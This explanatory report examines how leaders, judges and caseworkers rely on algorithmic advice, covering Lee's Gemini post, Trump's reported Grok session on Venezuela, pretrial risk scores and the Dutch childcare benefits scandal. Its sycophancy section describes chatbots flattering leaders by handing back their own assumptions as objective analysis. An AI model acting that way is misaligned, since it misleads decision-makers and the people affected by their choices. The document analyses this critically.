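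Even the answer to a neutral question can depend on the order in which the options are listed. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had language models choose between pairs of candidates for promotions, university places, loans and the like. Most models tended to favour whichever candidate the prompt listed first. A person who asks only once cannot tell that swapping the candidates might have changed the answer. Lazar wants officials to be able to rule out this kind of defect, in which a trivial change to the input reverses the result.

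This defect is easy to check for. A leader can have an aide ask the question again in a fresh conversation, with the opposite slant or with the options in a different order, and see whether the conclusion changes. Because Lee had published his answer, the opposition in South Korea was able to do roughly this within about two days, without needing to understand the mechanism.

Public checking showed how much Gemini's answer depended on the question, but it did not stop politicians from citing Gemini as an authority whenever it agreed with them, or settle whether the chiefs should attend. The most useful contribution to that debate was probably Lee's promise, in a separate post, not to direct the investigation of specific cases, just as he does not tell ministers to grant specific permits. Koreans can hold him to it, and it addresses the worry about independence more directly than Gemini's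 reading of the law did.

### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

On 1 October 2026 TIME published "What Trump Has Built", a profile by Eric Cortellessa. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) summarises the profile's account of a secret White House meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, at which Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. He asked about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official at the meeting said Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro in January, and Venezuelans did celebrate in large numbers. Trump left the meeting thinking Grok was "ingenious".

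The capture and the celebrations are public facts, but the account of Trump's question and Grok's answer rests on one unnamed official's recollection. Any influence of the answer on the operation is inferred, and The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. *Dezvăluire Time*, from the Romanian broadcaster ProTV's Știrile ProTV, adds that TIME's account does not say Grok recommended the capture.

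The idea also predated the conversation. According to Adevărul's *Trump s-a consultat cu Grok înainte de capturarea lui Maduro*, by December the United States was already attacking Venezuelan boats it accused of drug smuggling. It was preparing a naval blockade and had designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation. Officials were drafting plans for Venezuela after Maduro, including control of its oil and minerals. Grok's answer may have made Trump more comfortable with a plan he already favoured, or made no difference.

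If it did make him more comfortable, that would be a reason for concern even though the answer was right. Besides how Venezuelans would feel, Trump had to consider how many people might die, whether the operation was legal and who would govern afterwards. A reassuring answer about public feeling covers none of these other issues, but a leader who has just spent hours asking questions may feel that he has examined the decision thoroughly. The setting was also a concern, because Musk, who owns the company behind the chatbot, was in the room and had an obvious interest in impressing the customer. Goldman advises laypeople to look for signs of bias like this in an expert. Nobody has reported that Musk steered the answers, but the session could have worked as a sales demonstration without that.

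### What one correct prediction is worth

Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was very good from its prediction about Venezuela, but the prediction is weak evidence of that. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, and a prediction that "many" people would celebrate was almost certain to be right in a country of tens of millions, so a poor forecaster would probably have said the same.

Suppose Trump initially thought Grok was equally likely to be a good or a poor forecaster of foreign reactions. Suppose also that a good forecaster gets questions this easy right 95% of the time and a poor one 85%. One correct answer would then raise his confidence that Grok is a good forecaster from 50% to about 53%. He would have learned more from a hard question. If a good forecaster would get it right 80% of the time and a poor one 40%, a correct answer would raise his confidence to about 67%.

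It takes a long unbroken run of successes to rule out that a forecaster is mediocre. A forecaster who is right with probability p gets n independent questions right in a row with probability pⁿ. By the usual statistical convention, a run counts against a given p when that probability drops below 5%. Trump had one success, but it takes five in a row to reject the idea that the system is no better than a coin toss (0.5⁵ is about 3%), and 29 to reject the idea that it is right only 90% of the time (0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%).

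Trump may not have had even that. He questioned Grok for hours, and the public knows only one of its answers. If Grok made other predictions that evening or on other days, people would remember and repeat the one that came true. A sound judgement about Venezuelans' feelings towards Maduro also wouldn't reveal much about how well Grok predicts, say, another army's response to a blockade. Dietvorst's participants gave up on a good model after seeing it make mistakes. Trump seems to have done the reverse and gained faith in a model after seeing it succeed once, but both read too much into a short record.

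### The letter about presidential records

Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior minority members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October in response to TIME's report. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they argued that prompts from Trump and his staff, and the outputs they received, "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records". Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Richard Nixon tried to keep control of his White House papers, the records of a president's official work belong to the public.

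The wording of the Act seems to favour them on Venezuela. It covers material that the president creates or receives in activities relating to his official duties, which would include a question about the likely reaction to a military operation but may not include questions about his legacy. The guidance for federal agencies is more open to interpretation. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI material if they rely on it in decision-making, conduct official business with it or build it into an agency system. Agencies decide for themselves whether material is a personal convenience or a federal record. A test of reliance would be awkward to apply to a president, since the conversation may be the best evidence of whether he relied on it.

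Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted to know whether the White House keeps logs of chatbot use, including use of commercial apps outside its records systems, and whether vendors can read its prompts or train models on them. They also asked about limits on entering classified information and about Trump's own use, including any use with outsiders such as Musk present. As examples of the danger of bad AI advice, they cited an American strike on an Iranian school and an AI-based intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, though neither episode shows that Grok was involved.

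The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* quotes one complaint that Trump had "consulted Grok — but not Congress" about a military deployment. This complaint did not depend on the quality of the advice, because he would also have bypassed Congress if he had asked only the best analysts in the country.

A White House official told Politico that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". Which records that covers depends on what the administration thinks the law requires. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch unless a court disagrees, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*.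 A spokeswoman said at the time that Trump would still keep a rigorous retention programme, and that staff could not delete emails or documents from the White House system. But a conversation in a commercial app, perhaps on a visitor's phone, might never enter that system.

The law was still in dispute when the two lawmakers wrote. CBS News' *Lawsuit challenges Justice Department memo that declared presidential records law unconstitutional* reports that the American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight had sued to make the White House follow the Act. They won a court order, and according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026), the case was before a federal appeals court by late August. The change in control of Congress may matter more than the lawsuit. Members of the minority can request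 a briefing but cannot compel one. The Republicans lost both chambers in the November midterms, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records, so the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress sits in January 2027.

### Sycophancy toward leaders

Na accused Lee of asking for agreement, but a chatbot may agree without being asked. This tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is called sycophancy, and leaders are unusually exposed to it. They have learned to trust their own instincts by winning a long series of contests, and a president with rivals inside the government has some reason to read disagreement as disloyalty.

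The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A president can at least guess at a human flatterer's motives, but software appears to have none. Trump's reported session fits the worry, if the official's account is right, because Grok's answer suited a policy that was already under way. The answer was also accurate. Sycophancy is hard to detect from a single exchange because an honest adviser would sometimes give the president the same welcome answer.

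The value of an adviser's agreement depends on how often the adviser agrees when the president is wrong. Suppose a president is 70% confident in a plan and consults a system that endorses 90% of his good plans and 80% of his bad ones. Its endorsement should raise his confidence only to about 72%. But the system objects to bad plans twice as often as to good ones, so an objection should lower his confidence to about 54%. He should therefore give little weight to a sycophantic system's praise and much more to its rare objections. People tend to do the opposite, following advice when it fits what they already believe and ignoring it otherwise. This habit, called selective adherence, would lead the president to ignore the system's most informative answers.

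The computer security expert Bruce Schneier thinks developers could fix the overconfidence and obsequiousness of current AI systems. At a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026), he said these traits come from corporate decisions and are not inherent in the technology. He expects governments to build their own models for sensitive work, which would keep their data away from private companies. He also warned that any AI in a position to advise a government "will be hacked", and that Russia is already manipulating training data.

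A model that the government owns might resist foreign influence better than a commercial one, but it could easily be more flattering, since the people who commission and adjust it would work for the person it advises. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a "TrumpGPT" that developers train on a president's speeches, orders and posts and then install throughout the executive branch, where it checks every memo against his predicted preferences. It could even generate presidential opinions on matters he had never considered. Rozenshtein considers this a recipe for autocracy, though supporters could call it democratic, because the president and vice president are the only officials whom the whole nation elects. TrumpGPT would also be a flawed source of advice, because a system that predicts what the president thinks cannot alert him to his mistakes.

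### AI with an official title

Two governments have given AI systems formal positions. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, to analyse decisions and offer technical advice. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister to rid public procurement of corruption. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's online services portal, where it helped people obtain documents. As a minister it gave a speech to parliament by video, over the opposition's protests. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

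Official titles for AI systems matter less than they seem to. The Emirati system advises and ministers decide, so the arrangement depends, as with any decision aid, on whether ministers can recognise bad advice. Grok held no office when Trump consulted it. US law on delegation would not cover that kind of influence either, because a president who signs whatever a system recommends has still formally decided everything himself, and a court would struggle to establish otherwise. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that some powers belong to the president alone, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. He leaves open whether the Constitution also imposes a duty of independent judgement, which a president would breach by deferring to an AI.

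### Safeguards for leaders who use chatbots

Keeping the prompts is the most basic protection, because the others are hard to enforce without it. A log of both question and answer lets an investigator see whether the question was loaded and try it again with different wording. Over time it would also give the government a track record for the system, including predictions that never reached the press. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make funding for a presidential AI system conditional on its saving prompts, outputs and logs. The drawback is delay, because presidential records go to the National Archives at the end of an administration and a president may claim executive privilege over his deliberations. A log also cannot show how much weight the president gave to an answer.

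Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance, answered a Korean reporter's questions about the Lee affair and published the full exchange. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) argues that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. This takes extra work with chatbots, because the references a chatbot lists may not be the sources of its answer. Readers can still look them up and see whether they support the answer. When Bryson used an AI-generated image in a talk, the slide showed the prompt and the name of the system. Lee named the system he used, which is more than many politicians would do. If he had also given the exact question, his critics could have tested his answer instead of collecting rival ones.

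Bryson also recommends trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask colleagues from several disciplines about a hard problem. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026 Google's and Microsoft's AI tools both repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas. Comparing the two would not have exposed those falsehoods, and using a foreign model would create a risk of espionage for a president. Asking more models also does not correct a slanted question, because five models asked to refute the president's critics may well all do so.

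A person can tell the president that he has asked the wrong thing. Rozenshtein argues that expert dissent and bureaucratic friction, which believers in strong presidential control treat as a malfunction, may protect the country from tyranny. He also warns that a legal requirement for a human in the loop could become rubber-stamping. Staff can object only if they see the exchange, know the subject and expect to keep their jobs afterwards. A secret meeting with the chatbot's owner hides the exchange from nearly everyone in the government. A TrumpGPT that screened memos for loyalty would make staff less confident that they could object and keep their jobs.

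Bryson doubts there is any simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well. She would rather have a network of institutions hold powerful people to account, and strengthen that network as their decisions become more important. South Korea had something like this in October, when opposition parties, a parliamentary audit and the press all challenged Lee's post within days, and he and his office had to explain themselves. More was at stake in Washington, where the conversation concerned a military operation abroad rather than a few seats at a meeting, but members of Congress learned of it from a magazine nine months after the operation was over.

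## Judges and risk scores

Judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail are easier to study than presidents' decisions in a crisis, because presidents face few crises and nobody can say how one would have gone under a different decision. Judges make thousands of similar pretrial decisions a year, and the courts soon learn whether the people they released returned to court and whether they were arrested again. Many American judges see a risk score when they make these decisions, so researchers can study how officials with real power use a decision aid's advice, and whether they improve on it when they reject it.

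### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known scores, and its whole formula is public. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing, whether they will be arrested again before trial, and whether they will be arrested for a violent offence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, and does not use race or sex.

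Each fact is worth a fixed number of points. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the points for missing a hearing:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed one hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Missed two or more hearings in the past two years | 4 |
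| Missed a hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 4 of 7 possible points. A published table converts the total to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. The score for a new arrest works the same way, using seven facts worth up to 13 points. The points for violence produce only a flag that is on or off.

The judge usually sees a recommendation as well as the scores. Each court system writes a matrix that matches combinations of scores to conditions of release, such as regular check-ins with an officer. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research now advises that the matrix should never include detention or money bail, and that the report should express scores as the likelihood of success. Earlier versions had fewer restrictions, and the one that Dane County, Wisconsin, tested recommended cash bail.

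A judge using the PSA can therefore know both how the system works and why it gave a particular score, which makes some faults easy to spot. For example, a 22-year-old defendant gets two points towards the new-arrest score that they would not get at 23, and the judge can decide how much weight to give those points. A defence lawyer who sees two points for a missed hearing can explain that the client was in hospital that day.

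The formula does not show how often the score is right. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), cites an analysis of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Researchers measured how often a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. This happened between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The tools therefore put roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

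### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS is a rival tool from Northpointe, now equivant, which treats the formula as a trade secret. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, outsiders who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a weighted sum. If they are right, COMPAS is opaque because its owner will not publish the formula, and a legislature could fix that by requiring disclosure. A large neural network would remain hard to follow even if its owner published everything.

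The leading case on COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car during a shooting. He denied any part in it, said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk charts, and a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years.

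Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the formula was secret, so he could not challenge its scientific validity, and because COMPAS takes gender into account. The court unanimously rejected both arguments. It accepted the use of gender because including it made the predictions more accurate. There is some evidence for this, as tools that ignore gender can overstate the risk that women pose.

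On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record used to produce his score. This protects defendants less than it seems to, because someone who confirms that every answer is correct still cannot find out whether the company gave one of them too much weight. The court also reasoned that the score had not decided the case. According to equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the justices relied on the sentencing judge's explanation that other, independent factors supported the scores.

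The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must also carry a written warning. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, the warning states that the formula is secret and that COMPAS has not been validated in Wisconsin. It also states that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers designed it to help prison authorities place and manage offenders.

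### Whether a warning can replace understanding

A warning that is the same in every case cannot help a judge tell which scores are wrong. At best, judges respond by giving all scores less weight, but they cannot learn from the warning how much less. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, and then sees a high score for a Black defendant, cannot tell whether to lower the score a little or ignore it.

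Loomis's case suggests that judges may not heed warnings, because his report already had one. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also knew that their aid could fail, and most of them still followed it when it was wrong.

Under the court's rule that a score must not be decisive, a judge may use a score only if the other evidence would have led to the same sentence, in which case the judge did not need it. The score may still have added confidence to a conclusion the judge had already reached, but judges have no reliable way of knowing what they would have decided without seeing it.

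Local figures would be more useful than the warning. Suppose a county found that 55 of every 100 people with a given score committed another crime within three years, and that the figure was about the same for Black and white defendants. A judge could use that without seeing the formula, just as the commuter relied on the navigation app. The court could have made such figures a condition of using COMPAS, but it allowed the score without them and required the warning to state that Wisconsin had none.

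In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that a judge who considers a score must explain on the record, in a meaningful way, how they reasoned about it. This requirement does more than a warning because an appeals court can examine the judge's reasoning. She also complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS, and that the lawyers had few answers when the court asked how it worked.

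### Kentucky and Virginia

In several places, judges given risk scores have gone back to their old habits, although the concern behind the Loomis warnings was that they would rely too heavily on the scores. Kentucky has used some form of risk score in bail decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, partly to reduce its jail population, according to a 2018 American Constitution Society brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac.

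Stevenson, a law professor, compared bail decisions before and after the 2011 law, using data on more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that increase was gone by the start of 2016. The share who got out of jail at all rose only slightly even at first, presumably because many defendants could already pay their bail before the law. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. The law changed other parts of the justice system too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

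*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can put part of the blame on it.

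Virginia brought risk scores into felony sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for a recommendation against prison. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so it probably caused any difference in their sentences. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore took the recommendation into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

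Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders covered by the policy with those outside it, before and after the change. High-scoring offenders received longer sentences and low-scoring offenders shorter ones, but the average sentence stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the dangerous offenders. Judges relied on the scores less over time.

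Age was much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the change, the chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but led to harsher sentences for the young.

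Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet these offenders' sentences got shorter on average. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge far more than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges political cover to be as lenient as they already wanted to be. If so, the scores affected sentences even though judges learned nothing about risk from them.

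### How good judges' overrides are

The Virginia study shows that judges depart from recommendations for reasons of their own, but it does not show whether they are better at predicting who will misbehave. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) tests their predictions using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence before trial, so in principle they had no other goals.

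The tool was much like the PSA. It added up points for a defendant's age, record, charges and similar facts, and converted the totals to scores from 1 to 6. Judges saw the recommendation, the scores and the facts behind them. The recommendation affected their decisions: release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where it switched from release to detention. But judges detained 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

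Judges also differ in how lenient they are, and a strict judge is not necessarily a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure is

ΔM = (misconduct rate among people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share).

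If ΔM is positive, the judge's departures from the tool's ranking made the decisions less accurate.

Comparing judges with a risk tool is difficult because judges jailed some of the people the tool would have released, and nobody can observe whether those people would have come to court. Researchers cannot safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the score did not reflect. They call this the selective labels problem, and it affects nearly every comparison of judges with algorithms.

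The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, depending on who was on shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all of them. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of several score cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate if the tool decided whom to release.

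Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, although that estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 percentage points). The version later published in a journal reports the same main findings.

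The study's averages suggest that the detentions prevented little misconduct. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, which is about 13.2 cases of misconduct. Releasing everyone would have led to an estimated 14.7 cases. Detaining 17 people therefore prevented about 1.5 cases, while detaining 17 at random would have prevented about 2.5. The estimate of 14.7 could easily be off by one case, so judges as a group may have done slightly better than chance, but they clearly did worse than the tool.

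The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information that the tool did not have. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) describes a survey in which these judges put more weight on factors such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

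The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more people, including defendants with low scores. The better judges largely ignored such cases. The two groups had similar politics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

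Judges probably cannot tell which group they belong to, because they never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. A court can identify each judge's group by pooling the results of many judges.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official who set bail saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The official chose between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out, and a signature bond, which requires no money.

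Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The team, which included the statistician Kosuke Imai, compared the official's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including the recommendations that the official had not seen:

| Share of cases | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA and official both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
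| PSA and official both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, official chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, official chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose from about 70% to about 75% when the official saw the PSA. The official imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, so it mostly changed who had to pay.

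The trial also dealt with unobserved outcomes. The official can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it. Researchers can observe only the first. Because chance decided which hearings included the PSA, both groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 700 in every 1,000. If the official gives signature bonds to 620 of those 700 without the PSA and 640 with it, the number of needless bail orders falls from 80 to 60. The reduction would still be 20 if the share were 750 in every 1,000, so researchers can calculate it without knowing the share.

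When Ben-Michael and colleagues made this calculation with the real data, they found no significant difference between how often the official made mistakes with the PSA and without it. The court never let the PSA decide a case, so they could only calculate a range of possible results for the PSA alone. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the official did. Llama 3, an open language model that is weak by today's standards, was also harsher than the official when the researchers gave it the same facts.

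*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the PSA, against 58% when the official did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group had a rearrest or other new criminal activity on record, compared with 27% in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

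Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well by risk in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed hearings only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail also seemed to make little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on a small cash bail. If so, even a perfect prediction could not have improved the outcomes much, and the trial is weak evidence of how well the official used the score.

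### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, while the official in Dane County did better than one. Part of the difference is that the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well each judge ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the official imposed it in about 25%, so some of the PSA's additional unnecessary bail recommendations came from its stricter cutoff. The PSA might have compared better with the official if its cutoff had been more lenient.

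The algorithms and the people also differed in quality. People can easily outperform a tool that sorts defendants poorly. The Dane County results are weak evidence about judges in general, because the 62 judges in the other study varied so much that a trial with one of the best would have led to the opposite conclusion from a trial with a typical one.

The 90% figure also depends heavily on assumptions about detained defendants. Without the extended line, Angelova and colleagues could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. The lower figure assumes that every detained defendant would have misbehaved, and the higher one assumes that none would have. Neither assumption is plausible. The random assignment of cases makes extending the line reasonable, and the result held up when the researchers varied the details.

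Risk scores have produced much larger benefits in simulations than in any court. In a study of bail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning algorithm could cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. But the researchers assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects when judges decide with an algorithm's help. They also cite a more encouraging pooled analysis of 22 studies, in which risk tools were associated with small falls in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

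Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely too much on scores, and think this should calm fears of automation bias. Judges do often refuse to defer. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. But frequent overrides do not show that judges are catching errors. The mid-Atlantic judges had a simple tool and could see the facts behind each score, yet most of their overrides made the results worse. This means they rejected too much good advice for each mistake they caught.

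### What a score cannot settle

Even a perfectly accurate score would not tell a judge how much risk to accept. Suppose a judge thinks that one needless detention is c times as bad as one crime or missed hearing that detention would have prevented. If the defendant will misbehave with probability p, detention is worth it only when p is greater than c(1 − p), which means when

p > c/(1 + c).

A judge who thinks needless detention is twice as bad as a mistaken release will detain only defendants with a risk above 67%, while one who thinks it is half as bad will detain anyone above 33%. They will reach opposite decisions about a defendant with a 50% risk, even though neither has misjudged the risk.

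The Dane County comparison also depends on this choice. For missed hearings, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the official did better than the PSA alone only if a needless bail order is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. Below that ratio, the data did not show that either did better.

Judging whether a score treats groups fairly also involves choosing a definition of fairness. After the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, researchers showed that a score generally cannot meet every definition at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 future offenders in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, the tool labels 60% of the future offenders high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk do offend. It therefore labels 50 people in the first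 group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. The label is equally accurate in both groups, but someone who will not offend has a 40% chance of being labelled high risk in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

Virginia's judges acted on a value of their own when they spared young offenders whom the tool rated as high risk. Many of those decisions look like errors if reoffending is the only measure. Someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would call them correct, even if the predictions were better. Value judgements can also be hidden inside the tool. Dane County's recommendations reflected the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct as well as the scores, so an official who read only "cash bail" could not tell how much of the advice was prediction and how much was local policy.

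## Caseworkers and benefits algorithms

Caseworkers in a benefits office answer to managers, who decide how many files they must close and may ask why they didn't follow the algorithm's recommendation, whereas judges who depart from a risk score answer mainly to appeals courts. Caseworkers' decisions also get less outside scrutiny, because people who have just lost their income can rarely pay a lawyer to contest them.

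In the 2010s, the Netherlands, Poland, Australia and the US state of Michigan each ran a benefits system that later became notorious or ended after a court ruling. The officials differed in what they knew about their system, what they could do about it and what they did.

| System | What officials knew | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model, from 2013 | That an application had a high score, but not why | Clear the family, ask for evidence or label the parents fraudsters | Often treated small mistakes as fraud |
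| Polish profiling, 2014–2019 | The person's answers and the resulting profile | Change the profile | Changed fewer than one in a hundred |
| Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Usually nothing, because no one looked at the case | Reject a fraud finding, if the case reached them | Issued or upheld thousands of false findings |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2020 | In some offices, that the method was unreliable and probably unlawful | Stop the scheme, if senior; complain, if junior | Kept it running until after a court ruled against it |

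### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government reimburses part of working parents' childcare costs, from about a third for rich families to 96% for poor ones. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so honest families often have to pay some of the money back. Paying before checking also makes the scheme easy to abuse. In one notorious fraud, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Under political pressure, the tax office, which runs the scheme, focused increasingly on catching fraud.

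In 2013 the Dutch tax office introduced a risk classification model for childcare benefit applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked. Its developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no information about why the score was high.

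The score the Dutch reviewer saw meant that an application resembled others that had contained mistakes, which is far from evidence of fraud. It did not indicate which mistake to look for, whereas a judge who sees two points for a missed hearing can ask what happened that day.

The office's rules then turned this vague suspicion into an accusation. The office stopped payments as soon as the model selected a family, before anyone reviewed the file. The reviewer asked the parents for more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. Reviewers could label parents fraudsters for any error, however small. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid.

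Under a further rule, the office recorded parents with the fraud label as having acted with intent or gross negligence, without checking, if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. These parents lost the right to repay in instalments. A single parent with two children, working full time on the minimum wage, could receive more than €3,000 a month. The rule therefore applied to the families least able to repay a large sum at once.

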